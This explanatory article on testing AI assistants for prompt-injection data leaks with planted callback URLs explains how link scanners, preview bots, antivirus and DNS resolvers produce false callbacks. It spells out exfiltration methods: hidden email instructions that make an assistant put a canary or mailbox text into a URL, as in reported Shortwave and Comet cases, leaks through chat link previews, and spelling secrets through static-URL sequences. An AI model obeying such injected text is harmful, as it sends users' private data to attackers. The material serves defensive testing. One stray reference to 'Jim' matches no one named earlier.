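# False callbacks from link scanners, preview bots and crawlers when testing AI systems for data leaks

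## Planted URLs, callbacks and the programs that fetch links

Security testers use planted URLs to find out whether an AI assistant leaks private data. A planted URL is a web address on a server the tester controls, placed where the assistant will meet it, such as in an email or on a web page. When any program requests that address, the tester's server records the request. The request is called a callback, and the server is called a callback server. Email scanners, antivirus services, chat apps and search crawlers also request web addresses routinely. Their requests, called spurious callbacks, can look like a leak when the assistant has leaked nothing.

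### An example test

Suppose a tester wants to check an assistant that answers questions about a company mailbox. The tester first puts a message in the mailbox that contains a canary value, a random string that stands in for a real secret. The string puts no real data at risk and is easy to recognise if it turns up elsewhere. The tester then sends an email from outside the company. It contains a planted URL and, in text too small to see, an instruction to find the canary value and open the URL with that value added to the end. Four seconds later, the callback server records a request for the planted URL.

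The hidden text is an attempt at prompt injection: text in material an AI system reads that the system wrongly obeys as an instruction. If it worked, the result was exfiltration, the movement of private data to a party not entitled to it. But the assistant is only one of the things that could have made the request. Others are:

- the company's email security gateway, a service that inspects mail and often visits its links before or after delivery
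- antivirus software on a machine where the message is open
- a chat app, if the company copies incoming mail into a channel and the app fetches the page to show a link preview (the title and picture under a link)
- a scanner on the tester's own side that checks outgoing mail
- an employee who saw the link and clicked it, perhaps by way of a link-rewriting service, which replaces links in email with ones that pass through a security check

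A search crawler probably didn't make this request, because four seconds is hardly enough time for the address to appear on a page where a crawler would find it.

The leak itself is quite possible. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Heinzelmann and Port, 2025) describes a very similar test of Shortwave, an email client that adds an AI assistant to a Google Mail account. Hidden text in one email led the assistant to search the mailbox for a sensitive message and write a link containing the body of that message. Nothing left the mailbox until the user clicked the link. A later version of the attack used the assistant's web-reading tool, and the user didn't have to open the malicious email. It only had to be in the inbox when the user pressed a ready-made "Find urgent emails" prompt. This version needed an optional browsing feature, and it ran without a further click only if the user had switched off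 a confirmation box.

The security firm Trail of Bits found the same kind of weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, during an audit that Perplexity commissioned before launch. Every exploit described in the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) sent the user's Gmail content to the testers' server after the user asked for a summary of a web page. In one, the browser's agent put the mail text into a URL and opened it.

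In both products, the assistant acted after a user had asked it for something. If nobody was using such an assistant during those four seconds, it probably did not make the request. An assistant that processes mail on arrival could still have made it.

### What a request carries

In the example, the planted URL might have the host name `k7f3.tester.example`, which identifies the server, the path `/offer`, which identifies a page on it, and the query `?ref=`, which holds further values for the server to use. A program that opens the URL sends all three parts to the server. A URL can also include a # sign, but *HTTP Semantics*, the IETF's technical standard for web requests, excludes anything after that sign from what the program sends.

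The receiving server can therefore store any text someone has put in the path or query. It needs no special software, since websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. Encryption does not help, because the connection ends at the attacker's own server. The user may also notice nothing, since, according to OpenAI, loading an embedded image or previewing a link can happen in the background. The IETF's web standard advises keeping sensitive information out of URLs because they "are intended to be shared, not secured".

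The log usually also records facts about the requester. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* lists the source address, the time and the user agent, which is the label a program uses to identify itself. These are useful clues, though any program can send a false user agent.

Before a program can send a web request, it has to look up the host name's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. As *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) explains, the program sends a query to a resolver, which may be run by an employer, an internet provider or a public service. The resolver queries the root servers, which refer it to the servers for the last part of the name, and those refer it to the name server for the domain. In the example, that name server belongs to the tester, who can record both the lookup and the web request that normally follows.

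A lookup gives the tester much less information than a web request. It contains the host name but not the path or query string. Its source address is usually the resolver's, so the tester can learn little about which machine started a lookup that comes through a large public resolver. Resolvers also cache answers for a while, so if two programs behind one resolver look up the same name in quick succession, the tester may see only one lookup.

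Sometimes a callback server receives a DNS lookup but no web request. *Introducing Burp Collaborator* (Stuttard, 2015), which announced a widely used callback server, took this as a strong sign that a network filter was blocking outgoing web traffic. That makes sense for the web applications Stuttard had in mind, which run on servers. In a mailbox, the lookup may come from displaying the link. Wicinski notes that browsers look up host names in advance, so displaying a page with a link on it can trigger a lookup. Trail of Bits' *Burp Collaborator* treats a lookup as a basis for deeper investigation, which seems about right.

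Lookups still matter, because the host name itself can carry data. The security company Thinkst runs Canarytokens, a service that supplies tripwires of this kind. According to Thinkst's *DNS Canarytoken*, a host name has room for about 125 bytes of encoded data, which is ample for a password or a canary value. The lookup alone delivers the data, even from a machine with no web access to the internet, a case described in Thinkst's *What are Canarytokens?*.

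The `k7f3` in the example is a random identifier. Callback servers issue a different one for every planted URL, so a request that arrives a day after the test can still be traced to the exact email that contained the URL. Stuttard presents this as a way to catch delayed effects, such as an administrator opening a stored page long after the test. The identifier does not show who requested the URL.

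### Static URLs and template URLs

A static URL is complete as written and carries no private data. Any program that can read the email can request it. If the callback server in the example recorded the planted URL exactly as it appeared in the email, any candidate on the list could have made the request. Even if the tester could show that the assistant made it, that would prove only that the assistant opened a link, which some assistants do as part of their normal work.

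A template URL has a gap that only a system holding the canary value can fill correctly. The planted URL in the example is a template URL with the gap at the end of the query. A scanner that visits the link as written sends the query with the gap empty. It will not guess the right value by chance, because a canary value of 16 random hexadecimal characters is one of 16^16, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possibilities. So if the correct string arrives, something with access to the mailbox has copied it into the URL. A mail gateway may have inspected the message that held the canary value, but an ordinary gateway visits links without following instructions in the surrounding text.

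A filled template URL is far better evidence of a leak than a request for a static one, but a plain search of the log can miss the string if it arrives encoded, as the mail text did in the Comet audit. Finding the canary value is also stronger evidence of a leak than not finding it is evidence that nothing leaked. Heinzelmann and Port warn that the same injected text can produce different outcomes from one run to the next, so the value may be missing from one run and appear in another.

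An attacker can also leak data using only static URLs. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes an attacker who has 36 ordinary pages, one for each letter and digit, and whose injected text gets the model to open them in an order that spells out a secret. No single request contains anything private. Leaking the 16-character canary value would take 16 requests, and in practice the attacker would have trouble. Requests can arrive out of order, and a browser that has stored a page may not request it again, which matters because all but about one in a million such strings repeat a character. Still, a tester who sees a run of requests for different static URLs should check the sequence before dismissing it.

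### Programs that fetch links

Web testers were getting false callbacks before anyone planted URLs for AI assistants. Sullivan (2023) reports in *Introducing CoWitness* that many callbacks came from protective systems in front of the application under test, run by companies such as Cloudflare. Zeltser calls planted URLs the noisiest kind of bait because people click on them and software that builds or indexes documents fetches any address it finds. PortSwigger, which makes the Burp Collaborator callback server, cautions in *Typical uses for Burp Collaborator* that a callback "doesn't always indicate a vulnerability" and may be intended behaviour.

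An automated fetcher is a program that requests URLs without a person clicking. Security products fetch only some of the links they check. Microsoft's Safe Links service, for example, compares links with a list of known malicious addresses, a check that sends nothing to the tester's server. But it "detonates" links with no established reputation, which means opening them in isolation in the background to see what they do. A planted URL on a newly registered domain is likely to fall into this group, so testers tend to plant links that scanners open.

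Pulse Security's *Sensitive data in URLs* (2026) found that some security products for laptops and phones automatically submit URLs to outside services such as urlscan.io, which keeps public databases of them. A callback could then come from someone with no connection to the company or the test.

Google separates crawlers, which discover and scan sites automatically, from fetchers, which typically make a single request on behalf of a user. In January 2026 Google added its Messages app to the fetchers because the app fetches pages to build link previews in chats. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. GPTBot crawls the web for model training and OAI-SearchBot crawls it for search, while ChatGPT-User may visit a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. A tester who finds an OpenAI user agent in the log therefore has to check which one it is, because a ChatGPT-User request could come from the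 assistant under test.

Chat apps call the fetching behind a preview "unfurling". By default, Slack unfurls links that users post, according to its *Unfurling links in messages*. Slack's robot reads as little of the page as it can, and a separate robot fetches images.

The table gives the usual behaviour of each kind of fetcher. Exact delays differ a good deal between products.

| Automated fetcher | What triggers it | When it typically acts |
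|---|---|---|
| Email security gateway | A message containing a link arrives | Before delivery, with some links opened later in the background |
| Link rewriter | Someone clicks the rewritten link | At the click, before the page opens |
| Antivirus service | A user receives or clicks a link on a protected device | Around that time, or later if the product passes the link to another service |
| Chat preview bot | A person or an AI agent posts a link in a chat | On posting; Slack then reuses the result for about 30 minutes |
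| Search crawler | The crawler discovers the URL on the public web | On the search company's own schedule |
| AI company crawler | The crawler discovers the URL on the public web | On the AI company's own schedule; separate fetchers act during a user's conversation |

### Two questions about any callback

When a callback arrives, the tester first needs to establish whether the AI system put private data into the request. In the example, the tester can mostly tell this from the canary value. If the value appears after `?ref=` in the logged query, the data has left the mailbox. If nothing follows `?ref=`, the tester has no evidence of a leak, whichever program sent the request.

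Discarding callbacks from known scanners and preview bots is often reasonable when the URL is static, but PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes a case where it would be a serious error. An AI agent talks to its user through a chat app such as Telegram or Slack. Injected text leads the agent to write a link to the attacker's site with the user's private data in the query, and the app fetches the link to build a preview before the user clicks anything. The preview bot treats this link like any other, and the log shows only the bot's address and user agent as the source, so a tester who filtered out preview bots would delete the record of a real leak.

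## Antivirus and network services that fetch a URL a second time

Some antivirus products, VPNs and internet providers request a page because someone else is opening it, whereas preview bots do so because someone has posted the link. They get the address from the user's computer or from network traffic, and usually send their own request a little later. The callback server then records two or three visitors for a planted URL that only one person or program meant to open.

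Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving each computer a unique URL. Each URL should then have exactly one visitor, and any other visitor almost certainly got the address from that computer or its connection. The main measurements of web requests date from 2013 to 2016, when far more web traffic was unencrypted, so today's rates could be quite different.

### Single-use URLs in online advertisements

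APNIC, the registry for internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, uses online advertisements to measure whether users' connections support newer internet standards. When a browser displays one of these ads, it fetches a few test URLs from APNIC's server. The system generates a new host name for every URL, so it can also detect when a second visitor fetches the same URL.

In *Here's looking at you*, Huston (2013) counted 29,171,864 of these URLs between 1 May and 18 June 2013. Of these, 612,089 (2.1%) were fetched from more than one IP address. In some cases a single device may have made all the fetches, since a phone's IP address changes when it moves from Wi-Fi to a mobile network.

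Huston's main explanation is web proxies, which internet providers run to save bandwidth by keeping copies of pages that their customers request. Some proxies take the URLs that customers open and fetch their own copies separately. Huston used two filters to see what remained without the proxies.

Huston first removed every case where both addresses belonged to the same autonomous system (a network under one operator). A provider's proxy usually sits in the provider's own network, so this should remove most proxies. The counts fell sharply. The second-busiest address had made nearly 11,000 repeat fetches before the filter, and the second-busiest after it had made 493. Huston reasonably took this as support for the proxy explanation, but the filter would also remove a security scanner that a provider runs on its own customers' traffic, and later work found providers that seem to do this.

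He then removed cases where both addresses were in the same country. The remaining list included Websense, a web-filtering company, with 53 fetches, and Covenant Eyes, with 32. Covenant Eyes is a US service that sends a report of a person's browsing to someone they trust, and it apparently visits the pages too. One Chinese address range had the most fetches, with 7,001, and the next highest entry had 156.

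Filtering out the busiest addresses would not have helped much. The 25 busiest in the unfiltered data made about 61,000 repeat fetches, at most a tenth of the total, and many less active addresses made the rest.

The following year, Huston repeated the exercise in *Who's Watching*, using the first 248 days of 2014. This time more than one address had fetched 317,309 of 123,110,633 URLs, or about 1 in 400. The apparent eightfold fall is weak evidence of a trend, because the article's table of countries gives 435,040 cases for China alone, more than its stated world total. Huston may have counted repeat fetches in the table and URLs in the total, but he does not explain the difference.

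In timing data from 2014, Huston found a strong peak in second visits 30 minutes after the original, with smaller peaks at 15 and 60 minutes. Proxies commonly refresh their stored copies at these intervals. Second visits from four ranges of Google addresses came much later, after an average of roughly 7 to 11 hours. These ranges dropped out of Huston's top 20 when he applied the same-network filter, which suggests that many of the original visits had also come through Google's network.

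### A browser that sent URLs to a remote service

In 2013, Huston could not explain how the busy Chinese system obtained URLs from people in 110 countries. He doubted it was an ordinary proxy. He also doubted it was a covert operation, since its operators made little effort to hide it and it always used the same address range.

In the 2014 data, the system typically repeated a request within three seconds, which suggested to Huston that it was very close to the user, perhaps in the browser. The average delay was about two minutes, so some repeats must have come much later. A second clue was that several of the most common user agents among the affected people contained a label that appears to belong to Sogou, a Chinese browser. Huston quotes a Wikipedia description of Sogou as connecting "to the cloud to recognize malicious websites and software".

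His most benign explanation is that the browser sent each URL to a remote service, which fetched the page to grade its content. He also considered spyware possible. Sogou is probably not the full explanation, because seven of the ten most common user agents did not contain its label, and the remote system identified itself as a different browser, Maxthon.

A second visitor of this kind can receive the complete URL. Huston prints a log example in which another Chinese mobile network repeated a request, including the entire query string, 68 seconds after the first. If an AI assistant had put a canary value in that string, the server would have received it twice, the second time from an unrelated address, and the two requests should be counted as one leak.

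### Delay as a fingerprint

Chung, Choffnes and Mislove (2016) identified many of the sources of these second requests in *Tunneling for Transparency*. They used Luminati, a paid service that routes web requests through the computers of people who have installed Hola, a free tool for getting around regional blocks. While looking for networks that altered web traffic, they found that their server sometimes received several requests for a domain they had requested only once, so they designed a separate experiment to find out why.

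For each Hola computer, the researchers created a new domain name that pointed to their own web server. They had the computer fetch the front page over unencrypted HTTP, then monitored the server for up to 24 hours for requests from other addresses. Of 747,449 computers, 11,234 (1.5%) drew unexpected requests. These came from only 424 addresses, which the researchers sorted by network into 54 groups.

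The table lists the six largest sources. Delays run from the computer's own request.

| Source | Type of service | Computers affected | When the extra requests arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | Antivirus | 6,571 | Nearly always two: typically one after 12 to 120 seconds and another after 200 to 12,500 seconds |
| TalkTalk | UK internet provider | 2,233 | Typically two: one after almost exactly 30 seconds and another over the next hour |
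| Commtouch (later Cyren) | Antivirus | 1,154 | After 1 to 10 minutes |
| AnchorFree | VPN | 461 | Within a second in 99% of cases |
| Blue Coat | Network security | 453 | Two, with one usually arriving before the computer's own request |
| Tiscali UK | Internet provider owned by TalkTalk | 363 | One, almost always after 30 seconds |

These six counts add up to 11,235, one more than the total for all 54 groups. Either some computers had visits from more than one source or one of the figures is slightly off, but the discrepancy makes little difference to the pattern.

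Chung and colleagues identified each source from the address's owner and the user agent, and also looked at which computers were affected. Trend Micro's visits followed requests from computers on 734 different networks, so the cause was probably software on the computers. TalkTalk's followed requests only from its own customers, so the cause was probably equipment in its network. With AnchorFree, the user's own request left the VPN from one of ten locations around the world, while the extra request always came from Menlo Park, California. The ownership of the addresses is solid evidence of who sent the requests, but the researchers could not inspect any of these systems, so their account of why each company sent them is partly inference.

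Some delays are distinctive enough to identify the source of a request. A second request after exactly 30 seconds probably reflects a fixed timer. TalkTalk and Tiscali shared both this delay and an owner, which suggests that they used similar equipment. Other delays overlap, so a request after 90 seconds could come from either Trend Micro or Commtouch, and a tester would need the requester's address to tell which. It could also come from the assistant itself, if the assistant spent those 90 seconds on other steps before opening the link.

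Blue Coat's pattern is the most likely to mislead. In 83% of cases, its first request reached the server before the user's, apparently because it held the user's request until it had downloaded the page for inspection. A tester who assumes that the earliest request came from the AI assistant would therefore pick the wrong program. With a template URL, the canary value would first arrive from a security company's address, even though the assistant had put it in the URL.

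These timings are from particular products in April 2016, and vendors can change them at any time. Services that check links automatically probably still tend to do so on a recognisable schedule, even if the exact numbers have changed. How much weight to give the delay when judging a callback depends on the other evidence in the log.

### Repeated DNS lookups

DNS lookups repeat far more often than page requests do. In *DNS Query Duplication*, Huston (2026) used APNIC's advertising system to record lookups of single-use host names on 1 June 2026. A browser commonly asks for two types of address record for the same name, so he counted a lookup as a duplicate only if both the name and the type matched an earlier one. Resolvers repeated 38% of about 146 million name-and-type combinations at least once. Huston had expected close to 2%, enough to make up for messages lost in transit.

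The repeats were also too fast for lost messages to explain most of them. About 45% arrived within 10 milliseconds of the original, long before a resolver would normally give up waiting for an answer. Of the repeats within 100 milliseconds, 82% came from a different address than the original. Huston thinks some resolvers send the same question by several routes to get a quicker or more reliable answer. When one resolver address sends the question twice, he suspects a fault in the equipment that distributes work among a provider's servers.

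Smaller peaks occurred at 6, 12 and 18 hours. The server set its answers to expire after 60 seconds, and each name was meant for one use by one user, so nobody should have looked it up again. Huston attributes the repeat lookups to some resolvers refreshing old entries on their own.

The rate ranged from 27% in Europe and western Asia to 61% in the Indian subcontinent. A tester's own rate will depend on which resolver the assistant uses.

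Caching can hide a lookup from the tester, but Huston's results show that one program opening one link can also produce several lookups from several addresses, and that another lookup can arrive the next morning although no one has touched the link. The number of lookups is therefore a poor guide to how many people or programs have read a planted URL.

Other systems collect host names and reuse them. Infoblox, a DNS security company, notes that much of the internet's DNS traffic replays earlier traffic, for reasons not entirely known. A commercial security product can cause much of this replay. Infoblox's *What a Show an Amplified Internet Scale DNS Probing Operation* describes how Palo Alto's Cortex Xpanse reacted to the random addresses returned in a large DNS scanning operation, multiplying the queries so much that it polluted the DNS records researchers rely on.

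Monitoring of this kind is fairly widespread. *Watching the Watchers* (2020) describes using one-time values to detect traffic monitoring from outside a network, and reports finding it in 268 networks. Some networks shared information about traffic with third parties, such as public DNS services. Others ran automated security systems that kept traffic records, looked up names for investigation or probed the sender in return. Neither this method nor a callback log can distinguish legitimate security work from eavesdropping.

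### Encrypted links

Chung and colleagues tested for repeat visits over plain HTTP, which lets an internet provider read the whole URL. Planted URLs today normally use HTTPS, which hides the path and query string from the provider. The provider can still see the host name in an ordinary DNS lookup, and usually again when the browser sets up the encrypted connection.

The path and query in a second request can help the tester work out where the visitor got the URL. Suppose an assistant opens `https://k7f3.tester.example/offer?ref=` with the canary value at the end. A provider that watches the connection could learn the host name and visit the site's front page, but it could not request `/offer` with the right value, because it never saw the path or query. If a second visitor sends the canary value, it must have obtained the URL somewhere the full text was readable, such as the user's computer,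 the browser, or a company proxy that decrypts traffic.

But host names alone are enough to attract later requests. Xing and colleagues (2024) studied what they call traffic shadowing, in which a party that observes someone's traffic later makes requests based on what it saw. They sent decoy DNS, HTTP and TLS traffic from 4,364 vantage points. TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS, is relevant here because it can leave the host name exposed.

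Encryption does much less to stop software on the user's own machine. In another experiment, Chung and colleagues checked 807,910 computers for interception of encrypted connections. They found that at least one website's security certificate had been replaced on 4,540 of them, and the antivirus company Avast accounted for 3,283 of these. Antivirus programs typically do this by installing a certificate of their own that the computer trusts, which lets them decrypt and inspect pages.

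An antivirus program that decrypts traffic can read a full HTTPS URL, but the experiment did not test whether it then requests the URL again. Avast is not among the six largest sources of repeat visits. Still, Pulse Security found in 2026 that some security products submit URLs to outside services, which suggests that the move to HTTPS has reduced repeat visits prompted by software on the user's machine less than those prompted by internet providers.

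### Assistants that run in the cloud

Many AI assistants open web pages from their developer's data centre. Such a request never passes through the user's antivirus software, VPN or home internet connection, so none of those services has a URL to copy. The repeat visits that Chung and colleagues measured are relevant mainly in three situations:

- the assistant runs on the user's machine, as an agent in a browser may do
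- a person clicks a link that the assistant wrote, as in the first attack on Shortwave
- the tester opens a planted URL on a laptop to check that it works

Testers can easily overlook repeat fetches caused by their own checks of a URL. With a schedule like Trend Micro's in 2016, a check at nine in the morning could produce another callback after noon, during the real test. The simplest precaution is to use a separate URL for checking and never plant it.

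Cloud hosting also weakens Huston's same-network filter. In 2013, two addresses in one network often belonged to a customer and that customer's provider. Today, an assistant and a link scanner with different operators may both run on servers from the same cloud company, which would put their addresses in the same network.

### Applying the rates to a test

The 1.5% figure is a poor estimate of the share of planted URLs that will receive a spurious second visit in almost any particular test, because the visits were so concentrated. Chung and colleagues report that 45.2% of the TalkTalk computers they tested drew extra requests from TalkTalk, about 30 times the overall rate.

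A published average describes a large population of computers, but a tester usually has one or two. Suppose an agent on one laptop opens 200 planted URLs. At an average rate of 1.5%, three of them would get a second visitor. If the laptop has a security product that re-fetches every page, close to 200 will, and two extra visits to each will produce about 400 unwanted callbacks. If nothing on the laptop or the network re-fetches pages, there will be none. A tester would learn more from opening a few fresh URLs on the test machine and leaving the callback server running for a day than from any published rate.

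The rates published by Huston and by Chung and colleagues counted only visits from a different address, so they would have missed software that fetched a page again from the user's own connection. The 24-hour limit would also have excluded any later fetches. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that people who install Hola are unlikely to be typical of internet users, and Luminati used only Hola's Windows and Mac versions.

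These visits should still depend on someone else's request. An email scanner may open a link that nobody has touched, but the services in this section acted because a computer was already trying to load the page. If a callback arrives from an antivirus company and the log shows no other visitor, a mail scanner may have opened the link. It is also possible that the assistant tried to open it, but a security product fetched the page first, judged it unsafe and blocked the assistant's request. The security company's request would then be the only record of the assistant's attempt.

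## Email security scanners in phishing tests

Companies that test their staff with fake phishing emails have dealt with false callbacks for years. Each recipient gets a different link, so the tester can attribute every visit to one employee. When an email security gateway opens the link to check it, the visit can look the same as a click, and the employee may then have to take a training course because of the scan.

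Marketers also track clicks with individual links, and they ran into the same problem. In the 2015 forum post *Add Easy Hack to Filter Out Bot-generated Score Changes*, a user of the marketing software Marketo complained that bots often clicked every link in an email, which made it pointless to rank potential customers by their clicks.

### From arrival to click

Safe Links is a useful example of how a gateway checks links because Microsoft documents each stage. Other products differ in the order of the steps and how many links they open.

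Safe Links scans the URLs in a message before delivery. Under the recommended setting, Microsoft holds the message until the scan finishes. If an administrator turns this setting off, Microsoft delivers the message even if the scan cannot finish. If the scanner opens the page, the callback server records a visit before the message reaches anyone's mailbox.

Some links skip this stage. Safe Links ignores messages with an S/MIME digital signature and does not protect links in rich text messages. It also leaves URLs on an administrator's "do not rewrite" list alone while the mail is in transit, though it may still block them when someone clicks them. If another company's gateway has already wrapped a link, Safe Links may be unable to process it.

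By default, Safe Links also rewrites links to point to an address ending in `safelinks.protection.outlook.com`. It does this separately for each recipient, and the rewritten links remain when someone replies to or manually forwards the message. Hovering over a link shows the original URL, so the change is easy to miss without looking at the message's source.

When someone clicks a rewritten link, the browser goes to Microsoft's server first. If the link leads to a known malicious site, the user sees a warning page. Otherwise the website opens, and Microsoft may also open the link in a sandbox in the background. One click can produce two callbacks, one from the user and one from Microsoft.

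Some companies turn rewriting off. Safe Links still scans links before delivery, and supported versions of Outlook query the service when a user clicks, but other mail programs may not. In Microsoft's example, an employee using such a program clicks a link that became malicious after delivery and falls for the attack because nothing checks the link again.

Delivered messages can set off further scans. Microsoft's *Attack simulation training deployment considerations and FAQ* says that when an employee forwards or replies to a simulated phishing email, Safe Links treats the new message as ordinary mail and may open its links. The simulation counts those visits as clicks by the employee. Reporting the email as suspicious can have the same effect if the company has not exempted its reporting mailbox from scanning, so an employee who correctly reported the email may have to take more training.

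*Understanding Clicks*, a guide from the security company Barracuda, lists two more sources of false clicks: mail journaling systems, which keep copies of a company's mail, and IT staff who open a reported link to see whether it is dangerous. The campaign software attributes all of these visits to the original recipient.

### Scanners that look like browsers

A phishing site can show a harmless page to a scanner that identifies itself and show the phishing page only to victims. Developers therefore have a good reason to make their scanners look like ordinary browsers.

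According to SpecterOps' *Like Shooting Phish in a Barrel* (2024), written by a consultant who runs simulated attacks, most link scanners are simple scripts that download a page's content. A website can recognise these scripts because they do not run the page's JavaScript. Some companies have therefore switched to automated browsers, which do run it but still have trouble behaving like a person.

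Some gateways also keep changing their network address. The SpecterOps consultant once thought a campaign was going extremely well, then found that the click rate was just under 100%. The gateway was opening every link in every email, from addresses around the world. The client operated in a single US state, so the false clicks were easy to separate by location, but this would not work for a multinational company.

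Other scanners can be identified by their user agent. In *Increase activity from Barracuda Sentinel email clicks*, another Marketo user, yukotakagi1 (2024), traced a rise in clicks to visitors with the user agent "Barracuda Sentinel (EE)". A product name like this is fairly good evidence of a scanner, and much stronger evidence than a Chrome-like user agent is of a person.

### Exempting the tester's mail

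One remedy is to put the tester on an allowlist, a list of senders whose mail the gateway does not filter. Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations* explains how a company registers the domain and IP address that the tester sends from. Microsoft's filters then take no action on the tester's messages. Safe Links still rewrites the links in them, but it no longer blocks the links or opens them in a sandbox when a user clicks. Microsoft also suspends its usual alerts for these messages and the process that removes spam and phishing emails after delivery.

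If the company also uses another firm's gateway, it needs a separate exemption there. Microsoft suggests checking that gateway when employees insist they never clicked.

An exemption makes sense for a test of employees, because the company wants to know what people do when a phishing email gets past the filters. For an AI assistant, an exemption changes what the test measures, because a real attacker wouldn't have one. The filters might stop the attacker's message before the assistant could read it, or Safe Links might block the URL.

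A leak in an exempted test is still a real flaw in the assistant, since filters miss some attacks. But it does not show that an outsider could have carried out the same attack on that company. If nothing leaks in a test without the exemption, the reason may be that the filters recognised that particular email. Where time allows, it is worth running the test both ways and reporting the results separately.

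### Decoy links, matching addresses and timing

Testers who can't or don't want to exempt their mail have to recognise the scanner's visits in the log. One method is to include a decoy link that people can't see.

SoSafe, which runs phishing simulations, hides such a link in every simulated email. If a visitor opens it, SoSafe marks all clicks from the visitor's IP address on that email as automated. It combines this with other signals, including the timing and source of each click, into a weighted score. SoSafe removes clicks that score above a threshold from the customer's reports but keeps a record of them.

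Buttondown, a newsletter service, puts a similar decoy link near the end of its emails. When something opens the link, Buttondown ignores the same machine's other recent visits. It includes the decoy even in newsletters with click tracking turned off, because a scanner's visit can also trigger actions such as unsubscribing a reader.

These methods can fail in several ways:

- The scanner may open only some of the links. If an email has one tracked link and one decoy, and the scanner picks one at random, half of its visits will look like human clicks.
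- The scanner may change its address between links, as the one in the SpecterOps campaign could have done. The visit to the decoy then won't match the visit to the tracked link.
- An employee may share an address with the scanner. Many offices send all their web traffic through one public IP address, so if a scanner uses the same connection, the filter can discard a real click.

SoSafe reduces the last problem by matching addresses only within one email, and Buttondown does so by considering only recent visits. The results could still omit an employee who clicks shortly after the scanner does. SoSafe warns that its filter is reliable only for clicks from Microsoft Safe Links.

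Timing is another clue. The SpecterOps consultant observes that gateways that open every link do so within seconds or a couple of minutes of receiving the email, because waiting longer would delay it. He suggests treating any click in the first two or three minutes as highly suspicious. The Marketo user who complained in 2015 proposed looking for clicks on several links within a second of each other, which a person could hardly do.

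Jericho Security's *Classify click false positives*, a guide for the company's support staff, uses a broader set of signs. Clicks are probably automated if they occur within seconds of delivery, occur at similar times for several recipients, or lead to no further activity. They are probably human if they come later, at different times for different people, and the visitor continues to the training page. Under the guide, staff can also classify clicks as "inconclusive" and should not assure customers that "These were definitely not real clicks." This caution seems right, because some people click within seconds and then close the page.

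SoSafe estimates that about 8% of all clicks on its platform are automated and expects some organisations with aggressive scanners to see reductions of well over 15%. Suppose a campaign sent to 1,000 employees records 150 clicks, each from a different person. If 12 of those clicks (8%) were automated, the true click rate would be 13.8% rather than 15%.

SoSafe, a vendor, published the 8% figure to explain a new product feature and does not describe how it calculated the number. If the figure comes from the same filter, it may be too low, since the filter can miss other companies' scanners. The 8% is also an average, and the share of false clicks varies widely. Some companies have almost none, while nearly all the clicks in the SpecterOps campaign were probably false.

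### Testing an assistant that reads mail

An assistant that works from a mailbox cannot read a message before the gateway delivers it. If the callback server records a request at 09:00:04 and the mail system records delivery at 09:00:10, the assistant did not make that request, assuming both clocks are accurate. The four-second callback in the mailbox example could well have come from a scan before delivery.

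Requests made after delivery are harder to judge, because the methods from phishing tests are designed to separate people from machines, and an AI assistant is also a machine. A tester who ignores every request in the first three minutes after delivery will miss those from an assistant that processes mail on arrival.

Hidden decoys have a similar problem. An assistant may receive the full text of a message, including parts people cannot see, and the injected instruction in the example depends on this. The assistant might therefore open the decoy too, and the tester would mistake the assistant for a scanner.

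A decoy link is more useful if the injected instruction does not mention it. A scanner that opens every link will visit the decoy, whereas an assistant following the instruction has a reason to open only the planted URL. However, a visit to the decoy does not prove that a scanner was responsible, because some assistants open links in email as part of their normal work.

Link rewriting can also hide a real leak. In the mailbox example, the canary value belongs at the end of the planted URL, after `?ref=`. After rewriting, the assistant may see something like this, in simplified form:

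`https://nam01.safelinks.protection.outlook.com/?url=https%3A%2F%2Fk7f3.tester.example%2Foffer%3Fref%3D&data=...`

The original URL is now encoded in the middle of the address, followed by Microsoft's own data. If the assistant adds the canary value to the end of this longer address, the value goes to Microsoft's server and probably no further. The callback server may then receive no request, or one with nothing after `?ref=`, which looks just like a scanner's request. In either case, a tester reading the log could wrongly conclude that the assistant didn't obey the injected instruction.

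Rewriting URLs does not reliably prevent this kind of attack, because a capable model may work out the original URL and put the canary value in the right place. The tester should check the source of the delivered message to see what the assistant received. If the assistant logs the URLs it tried to open, the log will also show where it put the value.

If a company has turned off URL rewriting, whether Safe Links checks a link when someone clicks it depends on the mail program. An assistant that opens URLs from its developer's servers probably won't query Safe Links, so it would be in the same position as Jim.

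The tester wrote the link in all of these cases, but the gateway can also open a link that the assistant wrote. For example, the injected text might lead the assistant to email a colleague the planted URL with the canary value filled in. Safe Links can scan mail between employees, and Microsoft recommends turning this on. If Safe Links opens the link, the canary value reaches the tester's server before the colleague has seen the message, which is a real leak, as with the chat preview bot.

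### Links that work only once

Many websites have links that trigger an action as soon as a program opens them. The IETF's web standard treats an ordinary page request as read-only, so a scanner should be able to open a page without changing anything, but these websites don't follow that rule.

The SpecterOps article describes how gateways can break password resets. A website emails the user a link that works only once. The gateway opens it first to check whether it is safe, so it no longer works when the user clicks. Requesting another link doesn't help, because the gateway will open that one first too. Some gateways avoid the problem by checking the page just after the user visits it, but according to the article, most check it before.

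Buttondown's decoy link exists mainly to prevent this kind of harm. A scanner can unsubscribe readers who wanted to stay. It can also open the confirmation link for an address that a bot signed up, which confirms a subscriber who never asked for the newsletter.

It is unclear how common the problem is today. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) tested 24 kinds of password-reset and backup-code links on their own accounts. Opening the links did not invalidate the accounts' credentials or generate new codes. However, the researchers chose these types because they had found examples in public databases, often after a scanner had visited the links. Links that stop working after one visit would be less likely to appear in that sample.

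For links with limited uses, Pulse Security recommends that developers allow at least three visits or make the user press a button before anything happens. Testers should take similar care with planted URLs. If the server shows the text meant for the assistant only once, the gateway may receive it first, and the assistant will then get an error page.

### Private links on urlscan.io

A scanner can do more lasting harm if it passes the URL to a public database. The best-documented case involves urlscan.io, which opens each URL it receives and saves a report about the page, including a screenshot. Anyone can search the public reports.

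Tinder's *How to Categorize and Prevent Risks of Sensitive Links in URLScan* describes an early leak from GitHub, which submitted a URL to urlscan.io every time a customer built a website with GitHub Pages. GitHub set these scans to public, and between January and September 2021 they revealed the names of private projects.

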